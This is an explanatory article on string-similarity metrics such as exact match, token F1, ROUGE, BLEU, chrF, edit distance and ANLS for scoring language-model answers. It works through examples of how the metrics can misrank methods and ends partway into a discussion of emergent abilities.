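# Choosing string-similarity metrics for scoring generated answers

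## What it means to score an answer against a reference

A string-similarity metric is a formula that scores a text by comparing its characters or words with those of another text. To grade a language model, researchers ask it a question and use a metric to compare the text it generates (the output) with an answer that somebody wrote or approved in advance (the reference). Exact match gives 1 if the output and reference are identical after some clean-up, and 0 otherwise. Token F1 measures how many words the two texts share. ROUGE is a family of scores for shared runs of words, or for the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order. Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character changes that turn one text into the other. None of these metrics accounts for meaning, so they all treat "a dozen" as no closer to "12" than to "17".

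### From one answer to a ranking

An evaluation usually compares several methods on a set of questions. A method may be a model, a way of prompting it, or a whole pipeline that includes a search engine. Every method answers every question, the metric scores each answer, and researchers rank the methods by their average scores. *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics* (von Däniken, Deriu and Cieliebak, 2024) describes this procedure for machine translation, alongside the same calculation with human ratings. Researchers care about the average human rating and use the metric's average as a stand-in. The procedure works only to the extent that the two averages put the methods in the same order.

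Celikyilmaz, Clark and Gao, in *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020), call human evaluation the gold standard for almost every text-generation task, but it is slow and expensive. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues complained in *BLEU* (2002) that human evaluation of translations could take weeks or months, while developers needed to see the effect of changes they made daily. Lin estimated in *ROUGE* (2004) that even a simple manual evaluation of summaries, on the scale of the main summarisation contest of the time, would take over 3,000 hours.

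Researchers also can't easily reuse human verdicts on earlier answers. In a test of document search, each document has an identifier, so a judge's verdict on it holds for any later search engine that returns it. Answers have no such identifiers. According to *Question Answering Collections*, a page by the US standards agency NIST, different programs seldom return exactly the same string, and it is hard to determine automatically whether the difference between a new string and a judged one affects correctness. As a partial remedy, NIST wrote a pattern for each question and accepted any string that matched it.

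A string metric avoids the expense. It runs quickly, always gives the same score for the same texts and settings, and doesn't need a second model, whose mistakes and updates would affect the results.

### Precision, recall and F1

Several of these metrics rest on the same two fractions. In *SQuAD*, a set of reading-comprehension questions about Wikipedia articles, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) mention a case in which one person answered "monsoon trough" and another "movement of the monsoon trough". If the shorter answer is the reference and the longer one is the output, and we drop "the" as their scoring does, two of the output's four words appear in the reference, and both of the reference's words appear in the output.

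Precision is the share of the output's words that the reference also contains: 2/4, or 0.5. Recall is the share of the reference's words that the output also contains: 2/2, or 1. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R) = 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5 = 0.67

Exact match gives this output 0.

Either fraction alone is easy to inflate. An output that copies the whole article has perfect recall. To show how precision can be inflated, Papineni and colleagues imagine a translation program that produces only the words "of the". Against one of their references, an 18-word sentence that contains both words, its precision is 2/2 but its recall is only 2/18. The ordinary average of the two would be 0.56, which is too high for such a poor output. The harmonic mean is used instead because it stays close to the smaller number, and here it is 0.2.

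### Where the metrics came from

Edit distance, the oldest of these metrics, was first used to correct errors. Vladimir Levenshtein introduced it in 1965 in work on error-correcting codes, which let a receiver recover a message garbled by a noisy channel. A year earlier, Fred Damerau had described, in *A technique for computer detection and correction of spelling errors*, a program that checked whether a word missing from its dictionary could be turned into a dictionary word by fixing one wrong, missing or extra letter, or one swapped pair. Navarro's *A Guided Tour to Approximate String Matching* cites Damerau's figure that a single such change corrects 80% of misspellings, and lists speech recognition and searching scanned text among the later uses. In all these uses, one string is a damaged copy of the other, and the distance measures the damage. A model's answer is not a damaged copy of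 the reference, so it can be a small distance away and still be wrong, as "1941" is when the reference is "1947".

Papineni and colleagues modelled BLEU, a score for translations, on word error rate, which speech researchers used for transcripts, but loosened it to allow for legitimate differences in wording and word order. BLEU is based on precision over runs of one to four words. Lin adapted the idea to summaries with ROUGE, which began as a measure of recall, or how much of a human summary's wording the machine's summary reproduced.

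Token F1 and exact match became standard in reading comprehension through SQuAD, where every answer is a stretch of text that a crowdworker highlighted in the passage. Rajpurkar and colleagues note that these answers are easier to evaluate than free-form ones. A present-day language model writes its answer from scratch, so it can word a right answer in many more ways than a program that can only copy from the passage.

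Researchers went on to use all of these scores for tasks beyond the ones they were first tested on. Papineni and colleagues wrote only that they "believe" BLEU could be adapted to summaries, and Lin's tests in the ROUGE paper covered only summaries. *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025) tabulates the task and data on which each metric's inventors first tested it. It finds that most metrics were initially designed with one task in mind and that the original tests are not comparable with one another. *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (Schmidtová, Mahamood and colleagues, 2024) counts 634 uses of automatic metrics in 110 papers from two 2023 conferences, on tasks from dialogue to story generation. BLEU and ROUGE were by far the most common. For 486 of the uses, the paper gave no reason for choosing the metric. For 65, the reason was that earlier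 work had used it, and for five, that it agrees with human judgement. A metric may well work on a task it wasn't designed for, but its inventors' tests are not evidence that it does.

### Right, good or better

People use a score to judge three things: whether a particular answer is right, how good a method is in absolute terms, and which of two methods is better. A metric can be suitable for one of these judgments and useless for another.

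Papineni and colleagues needed BLEU to match human judgement only on average over a whole test set, so they accepted from the start that it would misjudge some individual answers. For example, BLEU heavily penalises a program that writes "East Asian economy" if every reference reads "economy of East Asia", though nothing is wrong with the translation.

Absolute scores are also hard to interpret. The same human translations scored 0.3468 on BLEU against four references but 0.2571 against two, because there were fewer wordings to match. On SQuAD, Rajpurkar and colleagues scored one person's answers against other people's and got 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1. Most of the mismatches came from extra or missing phrases such as "movement of the", so the exact-match score doesn't mean that people get nearly a quarter of the questions wrong.

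Most evaluations are meant to compare methods, and two properties of a metric matter for that purpose. Strictness is how readily the metric withholds credit from acceptable answers, and discrimination is how well its scores separate better methods from worse ones. A strict metric can still discriminate. Suppose method A answers 80% of questions acceptably and method B 70%, and the metric rejects a quarter of the acceptable answers from each. A scores 60% and B 52.5%, which are both far too low but in the right order. Now suppose A is wordy and B terse, so the metric still rejects a quarter of A's acceptable answers but only a tenth of B's. A still scores 60%, but B scores 63%, so the metric ranks the worse method first.

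Papineni and colleagues relied on the first situation, in that they expected individual errors to cancel because BLEU treats all systems alike. Von Däniken and colleagues tested that assumption on XCOMET, which is a trained translation metric rather than a string metric, but their argument holds for any score that is averaged. For each translation system, they estimated the human rating that corresponds to a given metric score. Ranking by averages is safe only if that relation is the same for every system, and it was not. Among outputs that XCOMET scored 0.7, the average human rating was −5.2 for the system humans liked best and −10.2 for the one they liked least, where zero is flawless. As a result, XCOMET ranked the weakest of the fifteen systems twelfth and the best one second. More test questions would not have helped, because a larger sample reduces random error but not a bias towards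 one method.

Random error can also make a comparison unreliable. Papineni and colleagues checked for it by dividing their 500 test sentences into 20 blocks and scoring each block separately. The gap between their two closest systems, 0.0829 against 0.0930, was consistent enough across the blocks to be statistically significant. *Signal and Noise* (2025) applies a similar test to whole benchmarks. It compares the differences between models (the signal) with the variation in one model's score from one point in its training to the next (the noise). *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open language models, used this method to decide which benchmarks could guide development. It dropped some yes-or-no benchmarks because models tended to flip between always giving the more common answer and always giving the rarer one, a problem that changing the string metric would not fix.

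### Measuring agreement with human judges

Researchers compare a metric's scores with human judgements to find out whether it suits a purpose. They can check whether the metric and the humans agree on individual answers (answer-level agreement) or rank whole methods in the same order (system-level agreement). Human judgements are an imperfect standard for individual answers. In *Building a Question Answering Test Collection*, Voorhees and Tice (2000) found that assessors legitimately disagreed about whether a response answered its question, but that the comparison of methods remained stable.

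Three correlation coefficients are in common use. Each runs from −1 (perfect disagreement) through 0 (no relation) to 1. Take four invented methods:

| Method | Answers that humans accept | Average metric score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50 |
| B | 70% | 55 |
| C | 60% | 40 |
| D | 20% | 10 |

Pearson correlation measures how close the points lie to a straight line when one column is plotted against the other, and here it is 0.97. Spearman correlation is the same calculation on ranks instead of scores, so the size of the gaps between scores doesn't matter. It is 0.80 here because the metric swaps A and B. Kendall correlation is the number of pairs of methods ranked in the same order in both columns, minus the number ranked in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Here that is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

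All three describe the same table, in which the metric ranks the wrong method first. Pearson is so high because method D is far worse than the others by any measure. Without D it falls to 0.65. Older papers can have the same problem. Papineni and colleagues reported a Pearson correlation of 0.99 between BLEU and one group of human judges, over five "systems", but two of these were human translators who scored more than twice as high as the best machine. BLEU did put the three machines in the right order, but swapping the BLEU scores of the best and worst machines would give a list that still has a correlation of about 0.95 with the original. When there are few methods, a high correlation can also arise by chance. With ten methods, by the threshold that Lin gives, a Pearson correlation below 0.632 is not statistically significant at the usual 95% level.

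When the judgements are labels, such as right and wrong, Cohen's kappa is the usual measure. It corrects the raw rate of agreement for the agreement that two judges would reach by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a human and a metric each mark eight of ten answers as right, and both mark the same seven as right and the same one as wrong. Their observed agreement is 0.8. Two judges who each marked answers as right 80% of the time at random would be expected to agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 of the answers, so kappa is (0.8 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. A metric that marked all ten answers as right would also agree with the human on eight of them, but its kappa would be 0.

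## How exact match, F1, ROUGE and edit distance are computed

*A Survey of Automatic Evaluation Methods on Text, Visual and Speech Generations* (Lan, Zhou et al., 2025) classifies ROUGE and BLEU as word-overlap metrics and Levenshtein distance as an edit-distance metric.

One small example is enough to show how most of these metrics behave. Suppose a question asks for the date of a company's founding, the reference is "12 March 1998", and four models give these outputs:

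- A: "12 March 1998", which is identical to the reference
- B: "13 March 1998", which is wrong
- C: "It was on 12 March 1998, according to the company's founding charter.", which is right
- D: "March 12, 1998", which is also right

### Exact match and containment

Normalisation, the clean-up before exact match, is meant to remove differences that don't affect correctness. Hugging Face's *compute score*, a public copy of the official SQuAD scoring script, lower-cases the text, deletes punctuation, deletes the words "a", "an" and "the", and then reduces each run of white space to a single space. D becomes "march 12 1998", and C becomes "it was on 12 march 1998 according to companys founding charter". Neither is identical to "12 march 1998", so both right answers score 0, the same as the wrong date in B.

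Many questions have more than one reference. The script scores the output against each one and keeps the highest score, so extra references make the scoring more lenient, as they do with BLEU. For example, D would score 1 if "March 12, 1998" were a second reference. The script then averages the scores over all questions, counting unanswered ones as 0, and multiplies by 100.

Containment, a looser test, gives 1 if the normalised reference appears anywhere inside the normalised output, and 0 otherwise. C passes because it contains the three words of the reference together and in the same order. D still fails because its words are in a different order. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) gives a typical case in which containment helps. The reference is "1995" and the output is "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA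 in 1995." Exact match scores this 0, and containment scores it 1.

Containment ignores the words around the match. If the reference is "12 March 1998", the answer "It was not 12 March 1998" passes, and so does a list of every day in March 1998. A program that searches for characters rather than whole words will also find the reference "12" inside "1912".

Comparing exact match with containment can reveal whether a method has improved a model's answers or only their form. *Harnessing Image Question Dependence for Better VLM Test-time Reinforcement Learning* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for TTRV, a method that trains a model further on questions without showing it the answers. The model answers each question many times, and TTRV rewards the answers that recur. Across three models and eight sets of questions about images, 4,131 answers that had failed exact match before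 the training passed it afterwards. In 72.3% of these cases, the original answer already contained an acceptable reference, so the training had mostly trimmed or reworded it. Average exact match rose by 3.36 points, while containment fell by 0.41. The rise in exact match clearly overstates what the models learned, but the small fall in containment is weak evidence that they got worse, because a shorter answer is less likely to contain the reference by luck.

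### Token F1

Token F1 gives partial credit. Rajpurkar and colleagues treat the output and the reference as "bags of tokens", recording which words occur and how often, but not their order. For each word, the overlap is the smaller of its counts in the two texts. If the output is "1998 1998 1998" and the reference contains "1998" only once, the overlap is one word.

Let O be the overlap, m the number of words in the output and n the number in the reference. Precision is O/m and recall is O/n. Putting these into the formula for F1 gives a shorter version:

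F1 = 2 × O / (m + n)

B and the reference have three words each and share two, so B's F1 is 4/6, or 0.667. D shares all three, so its F1 is 6/6, or 1.0. C also contains all three, but it has 11 words after normalisation, so its F1 is 6/14, or 0.429, which is lower than B's even though C has the right date and B has the wrong one.

An output of m words that contains the whole reference, "12 March 1998", has an F1 of 6/(m + 3). The six-word answer "It was on 12 March 1998" therefore scores 0.667, the same as the wrong answer "13 March 1998", and any longer correct answer scores below the wrong one. With a longer reference, the same number of extra words would lower the score less.

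An acceptable answer can still get an F1 of 0, even though F1 gives partial credit. Kamalloo and colleagues list "s-block" and "s block" among the pairs that mean the same thing but fail to match. The SQuAD script deletes the hyphen without leaving a space, so "s-block" becomes the single word "sblock", while "s block" remains two words, "s" and "block". The two answers then have no words in common, so their F1 is 0.

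To score the whole dataset, Rajpurkar and colleagues take the best F1 over each question's references and average the results, so a question with a one-word answer counts as much as one with a ten-word answer. An answer's F1 is never below its exact match, unless normalisation deletes the entire answer, as it would delete "A". The gap between the two averages is the partial credit. On the SQuAD test set, random guessing scored 1.3% on exact match and 4.3% on F1, and the best model in the 2016 paper scored 40.4% and 51.0%. That model got about as much partial credit as people did, but we can't tell from the two scores alone whether it came from right answers with a few extra words, like most of the human mismatches, or from wrong answers that happened to share words with the reference.

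### ROUGE

ROUGE-N applies the same arithmetic to n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words. Its original form is recall:

ROUGE-N recall = n-grams shared by output and reference / n-grams in the reference

Dividing by the number of n-grams in the output instead gives precision, and the harmonic mean of precision and recall is ROUGE-N F1. Papers today may report either recall or F1 as ROUGE, and the choice makes a big difference for long outputs. C contains every word of the reference, so its ROUGE-1 recall is 1.0, but its ROUGE-1 F1 is only 0.375.

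ROUGE-1 F1 and token F1 use the same formula, but C scores 0.375 on ROUGE-1 F1 and 0.429 on token F1 because the software for each splits the text into words differently. A widely used Python implementation of ROUGE keeps "the" and splits "company's" into "company" and "s". It counts 13 words in C, while the SQuAD script counts 11, so the result is 6/16 instead of 6/14.

ROUGE-2 compares pairs of neighbouring words. The reference has two, "12 march" and "march 1998". B has only the second, so its ROUGE-2 is 0.5. C has both, so its recall is again 1.0, but it has 12 pairs and its F1 is 4/14, or 0.286. D's pairs are "march 12" and "12 1998", neither of which is in the reference, so a correct answer gets 0. ROUGE-2 is also useless for one-word references such as "1998", which contain no pairs, so even an identical output has nothing to match.

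ROUGE-L was designed to be sensitive to order without demanding that matching words be neighbours. It uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with or without other words in between. For D, this list has two words, either "12 … 1998" or "march … 1998", because "12" and "march" have changed places and only one of them can be kept. If L is its length, then:

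ROUGE-L recall = L/n

ROUGE-L precision = L/m

ROUGE-L F1 = 2 × L / (m + n)

D therefore scores 4/6, or 0.667, on both recall and F1. An inserted word lowers ROUGE-L less than ROUGE-2. "12 March, in 1998" keeps all three words in order and gets a ROUGE-L F1 of 6/7, or 0.857, but "in" splits one of the reference's two word pairs, so its ROUGE-2 F1 drops to 0.4.

To find L, a program fills in a table as it compares the two texts word by word. Each cell holds the length of the longest common subsequence of the words read so far. If the two current words are the same, the program adds 1 to the value from before both words. If they differ, it takes the larger of the values from skipping one word or the other. The last cell holds L.

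Accounting for word order rarely changes the result on short answers. He et al. computed token F1 and ROUGE-L after the same normalisation, and the averages were almost equal. One of their models, for example, scored 70.22 on token F1 and 70.14 on ROUGE-L. Most answers in such datasets are only a word or two long, so there is little to reorder, and reporting both scores adds almost no information.

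ROUGE-L is grouped with the word-overlap metrics, but it is also closely related to edit distance. If the only edits allowed are inserting or deleting a word, turning one text into the other takes at least m + n − 2L edits, where m and n are the texts' lengths in words and L is the length of their longest common subsequence. Dividing this number by m + n and subtracting the result from 1 gives exactly ROUGE-L F1.

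### BLEU and chrF

BLEU starts from precision but limits the credit for repeated words. Papineni and colleagues give the example of an output that is just "the" seven times, where one reference is "The cat is on the mat." All seven words occur in the reference, so ordinary precision is 7/7. BLEU lets each word match only as many times as it occurs in a single reference, which lowers the precision to 2/7. Token F1 and ROUGE cap repeated words in the same way.

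BLEU calculates this capped precision for runs of one, two, three and four words, then takes the geometric mean, which is the fourth root of the product. Papineni and colleagues found that precision falls roughly exponentially as the runs get longer. The geometric mean keeps single-word precision from dominating the result, as it would in an ordinary average.

One of their examples is an 18-word translation that begins "It is a guide to action which ensures". Across three references, it matches 17 of its 18 words and 10 of its 17 pairs. Counting the longer runs in the same way gives 7 of 16 and 4 of 15. Its score is:

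BLEU = (17/18 × 10/17 × 7/16 × 4/15)^(1/4) = 0.505

A second, much worse translation of the same sentence matches 8 of its 14 words and 1 of its 13 word pairs, but no three-word sequence. The factor for three-word sequences is therefore 0, which makes the whole score 0.

Papineni and colleagues knew that the geometric mean was harsh in this respect, but they expected zeros to be extremely rare because BLEU adds up the matches over an entire test set before it divides. For single short answers, though, zeros are routine. Output A has only three words, so it contains no run of four, and the original formula can't give it credit even though it is identical to the reference. Software often replaces zeros with small positive numbers, which is called smoothing, but a short answer's score then depends heavily on which numbers the programmers chose.

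The usual remedy for the inflated precision of very short outputs is to add recall, but Papineni and colleagues had several references for each sentence, and recall over all of them has an odd effect. Suppose the references are "I always do", "I invariably do" and "I perpetually do". An output that crams in all three adverbs recalls more of the reference words than "I always do", but it is a worse translation. BLEU instead multiplies the score by a brevity penalty. Let c be the total length of the outputs and r the total length of the references, using for each output the reference closest to it in length:

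brevity penalty = 1 if c is greater than r, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise

If a system's translations are 10% shorter than the references overall, the penalty is 0.895, which lowers the system's score by about a tenth. If the entire output were "of the" and the closest reference had 16 words, the penalty would be e^(−7), or about 0.0009. Long outputs need no separate penalty because unmatched words already lower precision.

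chrF, which Maja Popović introduced in 2015, compares runs of characters instead of words. This gives partial credit for different forms of the same word. "Charter" and "charters" are simply different words to ROUGE and BLEU, but all five three-character runs in "charter" also occur in "charters". The metric averages precision over the different lengths of run to get P, averages recall in the same way to get R, and combines them:

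chrF = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

When β is 1, this is ordinary F1. *chrF (character n-gram F-score)*, a documentation page from the translation software supplier Language Weaver, gives the standard settings as runs of up to six characters and a β of 2, which gives recall more weight than precision. With a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, the score is 0.833. With the two values swapped, it is 0.556. At this setting, chrF therefore penalizes extra text less than missing text, whereas F1 would be 0.667 in both cases. The variant chrF+ also counts matching single words, and chrF++ counts both matching single words and matching word pairs. By default, chrF is case-sensitive, unlike the SQuAD script.

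### Edit distance and edit similarity

Edit distance counts insertions, deletions and substitutions, normally of single characters. For B the edit distance is 1, because changing "2" to "3" is enough. For longer or rearranged strings, many sequences of edits are possible, and a program needs a systematic way to find the shortest.

The standard method is dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by first solving smaller versions of it and storing the results. Let E(i, j) be the distance between the first i characters of the reference and the first j characters of the output. Turning i characters into nothing takes i deletions, so E(i, 0) = i. Building j characters from nothing takes j insertions, so E(0, j) = j. Every other value is the smallest of these three:

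- E(i − 1, j) + 1, which deletes a character of the reference
- E(i, j − 1) + 1, which inserts a character of the output
- E(i − 1, j − 1), plus 1 if the two current characters differ, which keeps or substitutes a character

Here is the top left corner of the table for B, with the reference running down the side and the output along the top:

| | start | 1 | 3 | space | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
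| **start** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **1** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **2** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **space** | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| **M** | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The cell where "2" meets "3" has a 1 above it and a 1 to its left, so a deletion or an insertion would bring the total to 2. The cell diagonally above and to the left holds 0, so a substitution brings the total to only 1, which is the value entered. The remaining characters are the same in both strings, so the 1 carries down the diagonal unchanged to the bottom right corner of the full table, which holds the edit distance.

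For D the distance is 7. The shortest sequence of edits deletes "12 " from the front of the reference (three characters, including the space) and inserts " 12," after "March" (four characters). Edit distance has no operation for moving text, so the day counts as both a deletion and an insertion. For C the distance is 56, all insertions.

The computation grows with the product of the two texts' lengths. The table for C has about 900 cells, which is trivial for a computer, but two texts of 5,000 characters each need a table of 25 million cells.

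A distance of 7 would be trivial in a page of text and is serious in a date, so researchers usually divide by length. Dibia, Fourney and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models*, use this formula to estimate how much work a programmer would need to correct a piece of generated code:

edit similarity = 1 − edit distance / length of the longer string

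The distance can never exceed the length of the longer string, because substituting every character of the shorter string and inserting the rest is always enough to produce the longer one. The result always lies between 0 and 1. B gets 1 − 1/13, or 0.923. D gets 1 − 7/14, or 0.5. C is 69 characters long and gets 1 − 56/69, or 0.188.

The same procedure also works on words. Word error rate, one of the two representative edit-distance metrics named by Lan and colleagues, divides the number of word changes by the number of words in the reference. B therefore has an error rate of 1/3. C has nine extra words against a three-word reference, so its error rate is 3, or 300%. Unlike edit similarity, word error rate has no upper limit, so a few very long outputs can dominate an average.

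### ANLS

Average Normalized Levenshtein Similarity (ANLS) is edit similarity with a cut-off. *Scene Text Visual Question Answering* (2019) introduced it along with a set of questions about the writing in photographs, such as the name on a shop sign or the route number of a bus. A system for this task has to read the text in the image and then pick out the part that answers the question. If it picks the right part but misreads one letter, exact match gives it 0, while ANLS is meant to take off only a little.

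For each question, let NL be the edit distance between output and reference divided by the length of the longer one. The score s is:

s = 1 − NL if NL is less than 0.5

s = 0 if NL is 0.5 or more

If a question has several reference answers, its score is the highest s among them, and ANLS is the average score over all questions. *InfographicVQA* (2021), a later dataset of questions about charts and posters, specifies converting both strings to lowercase before comparing them.

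In one of the original paper's examples, a system read the brand name "bongard" as "zbongard", which is one extra letter in eight, so s is 0.875. In another, it read "kia" as "kin", for which s is 0.667. The cut-off is there because an output with half its characters wrong has probably come from a different piece of text, and partial credit would then reward a coincidence. Using ANLS instead of exact match can affect rankings as well as scores. A simple baseline that ignored the question and returned the most legible text in the picture came second on one version of the task by ANLS and fourth by exact match.

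This reasoning depends on where the errors come from. Answering "13 March 1998" instead of "12 March 1998" may well be a misreading if the system copies its answers from an image, but it is a factual error if a language model produces the date from memory. The ANLS score is 0.923 in both cases. *ViInfographicVQA* (2025), a dataset of questions about Vietnamese infographics, adopts ANLS on the grounds that it credits near-matches "while penalizing semantically incorrect answers", but the penalty for a wrong date like this one is less than 0.08.

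The cut-off also means that a trivial difference can move an ANLS score from 0 to above 0.5, because no output can score between those values. D has a distance of 7 and a length of 14, so its NL is exactly at the limit and it scores 0. Without the comma, "March 12 1998" has a distance of 6 and a length of 13, which gives an NL of 0.462 and a score of 0.538.

When one digit of a short number is wrong, the number of digits determines whether the cut-off reduces the score to 0. If the reference is "12" and the output is "13", half the characters are wrong and the score is 0. If the reference is "350" and the output is "360", a third are wrong and the score is 0.667, though there is no reason to think the second answer is closer to being right.

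### What the metrics ignore

The table gives the results for all four outputs. The exact-match, containment and token-F1 rows use SQuAD normalisation, and the ROUGE rows use the Python implementation's way of splitting words. Edit distance and edit similarity use the original strings, and ANLS uses lower-cased versions of them.

| Metric | A: identical | B: wrong day | C: right, in a sentence | D: right, reordered |
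|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Containment | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Token F1 | 1.0 | 0.667 | 0.429 | 1.0 |
| ROUGE-1 recall | 1.0 | 0.667 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| ROUGE-1 F1 | 1.0 | 0.667 | 0.375 | 1.0 |
| ROUGE-2 recall | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| ROUGE-2 F1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.286 | 0 |
| ROUGE-L recall | 1.0 | 0.667 | 1.0 | 0.667 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 1.0 | 0.667 | 0.375 | 0.667 |
| Edit distance | 0 | 1 | 56 | 7 |
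| Edit similarity | 1.0 | 0.923 | 0.188 | 0.5 |
| ANLS | 1.0 | 0.923 | 0 | 0 |

Only ROUGE-1 recall ranks all three right answers above the wrong one, because it ignores any words that an output adds to the reference. This is harmless in C but not in general. "12 or 13 March 1998" also has a recall of 1.0, although it doesn't settle on one date. The F1 versions do penalize added words, but they penalize each one equally, so nine words of hedging, nine words of false detail and nine words citing the company's charter would all lower the score by the same amount.

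None of the word-based metrics takes into account which words matter. All three parts of a date are essential, but an output that omits the day and says only "March 1998" gets a token F1 of 0.8. Abbreviating the month lowers the score more than omitting the day. "12 Mar 1998" is right but scores 0.667, the same as the wrong date in B, because in both cases one word out of three fails to match.

Edit distance has the same weakness at the character level. If the reference is "12 March 1998", then "13 March 1998" is the wrong day and "12 Narch 1998" is an obvious typing error, but each is one substitution away, so both have an edit similarity of 0.923. The correct abbreviation "12 Mar 1998" needs two deletions and scores only 0.846. Character-based scores are therefore a poor guide whenever the answer is a number, a date or a code.

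The metrics differ most in how they treat word order. D has the same words as the reference in a different order, and its score ranges from 0 to 1.0 depending on the metric. Token F1 ignores order, which is right for a date but wrong when the order carries the meaning. If the reference is "Brazil beat Italy" and the output is "Italy beat Brazil", token F1 is still 1.0. ROUGE-2 correctly gives this output 0, but it also gives D 0.

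## Why the metrics rank the same outputs differently

Suppose two methods answer a set of date questions like the one about the company's founding. Method X always gives the right date in a full sentence, like output C. Method Y always gives a bare date with one wrong digit, like output B. X is right every time and Y never is, but the metrics disagree about which is better:

| Metric | X: right but wordy | Y: brief but wrong | Ranked first |
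|---|---|---|---|
| Token F1 | 0.429 | 0.667 | Y |
| Edit similarity | 0.188 | 0.923 | Y |
| ROUGE-1 recall | 1.0 | 0.667 | X |
| Containment | 1 | 0 | X |
| Exact match | 0 | 0 | tie |

X has no errors left to fix, so it could overtake Y on token F1 only with a shorter answer.

### Differences in answer length

Much the same thing happens in published comparisons of memory systems, which store facts from a chatbot's earlier conversations and look them up when the user asks a question. Researchers often test these systems on LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations that run over many sessions. *Memory in the LLM Era* (2026) points out that the official code for each system comes with its own answering prompt, so some systems reply in sentences and others in phrases. One of its examples shows the same reversal as X and Y, with an F1 of 0.375 for a correct sentence and 0.667 for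 a wrong date. Cutting the correct answer down to "May 7, 2023" raises its F1 to 0.857. (It would be 1.0 if the scoring didn't count the comma as a word.)

The study then trimmed every system's answers in the same way and scored them again:

| System | F1 before trimming (rank) | F1 after trimming (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Zep | 35.93 (1) | 42.89 (1) |
| MemoryOS | 35.72 (2) | 37.36 (3) |
| MemTree | 35.36 (3) | 38.53 (2) |
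| Mem0 | 31.40 (4) | 34.55 (5) |
| LightMem | 29.88 (5) | 34.70 (4) |
| A-MEM | 26.90 (6) | 27.62 (6) |

Two pairs of systems changed places after trimming, although LightMem's new lead over Mem0 is only 0.15 points. The change at the top matters more, because Zep, MemoryOS and MemTree were within 0.6 points of one another before trimming and Zep led by more than 4 afterwards. On BLEU-1, which is BLEU computed on single words only, MemTree was already ahead of MemoryOS before trimming, by 29.88 to 26.15.

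In *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems*, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) measured how much the answering prompt alone can change the score. They gave GPT-4o-mini the whole conversation, with no memory system, and changed only the instructions for answering. Average F1 on LoCoMo was 18.7 and 36.1 with two of the prompts, and 52.9 with a third that asked for terse answers. That 34-point range is almost four times the gap between the best and worst memory systems in the table before trimming. Chen and colleagues attribute all of it to wordiness, but the terse prompt may also have produced more correct answers, and F1 alone can't separate the two effects.

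Another way to check whether F1 has misranked a set of methods is to grade the same answers with a judge model. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this for six memory systems on LoCoMo, using three sets of grading instructions. On F1, SimpleMem beat AMem by 0.268 to 0.116. The judge scored AMem well above SimpleMem under all three sets, for example by 0.480 to 0.294.

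F1 and the judge also differed on first place. Nemori led MAGMA on F1 by 0.502 to 0.467, but the judge scored MAGMA higher under two of the three sets of instructions. This reversal is less convincing because each system came first under the instructions from its own paper, the margin under the remaining set was only 0.016, and three of the survey's authors also built MAGMA. The other two systems, MemoryOS and MemSkill, kept the same ranks throughout.

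In other studies, different metrics produce the same ranking. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) compares models that read a whole document with models that see only retrieved passages. It scored the answers with token F1 and then with GPT-5 as a judge, and both methods ranked the conditions in the same order. The gap between the two approaches on answerable questions was larger under the judge. F1 had understated it by penalising Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for adding explanations to their yes-or-no answers.

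*What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents* (2026) also reports no systematic difference between how F1 and a judge rank its four agents. But the judge's averages for the four agents all fell between 3.22 and 3.39 on a five-point scale, so it hardly separated them, and its agreement with F1 is weak support. *Memory Tax* (2026), another study of memory systems, avoids F1 and BLEU because they can penalise a correct answer for its wording.

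### Strictness and the pattern of errors

Exact match demands that every word be right, so its scores fall quickly as answers get longer. If each of L words is right with probability p, and errors in different words are independent, the chance that the whole answer is right is p multiplied by itself L times:

exact match ≈ p^L

| Words in the answer | Exact match if p = 0.90 | Exact match if p = 0.99 |
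|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.82 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.61 |

With 20-word answers, a method whose word accuracy rises by 9 points can gain 70 points in exact match. A reader who sees only the exact-match scores could easily conclude that the method had learned to do something new.

If each word of an L-word answer is right independently with probability p, the whole answer is right with probability p^L. Exact match therefore exaggerates gaps in word accuracy but doesn't reorder the methods, because a higher p gives a higher p^L. The order changes when methods distribute their errors differently. Suppose method P gets every word right in 90% of its 20-word answers and every word wrong in the other 10%, while method Q gets each word right independently with probability 0.97. Q has higher word accuracy (0.97 against 0.90), but P has higher exact match (0.90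 against 0.54) because Q's few errors are scattered over nearly half of its answers.

Both rankings describe the outputs correctly, and which one matters depends on how the answers will be used. A single wrong word can break a shell command, so P is the better method for writing commands. Q is better for drafts that someone will correct anyway, because its outputs need less fixing.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

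The same formula is central to an argument about emergent abilities, which small language models lack and larger ones seem to acquire suddenly. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reports that accuracy on three-digit addition was 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for one with 13 billion, and 80% for one with 175 billion. Such jumps worry people who want to forecast what the next model will be able to do, including anything dangerous.

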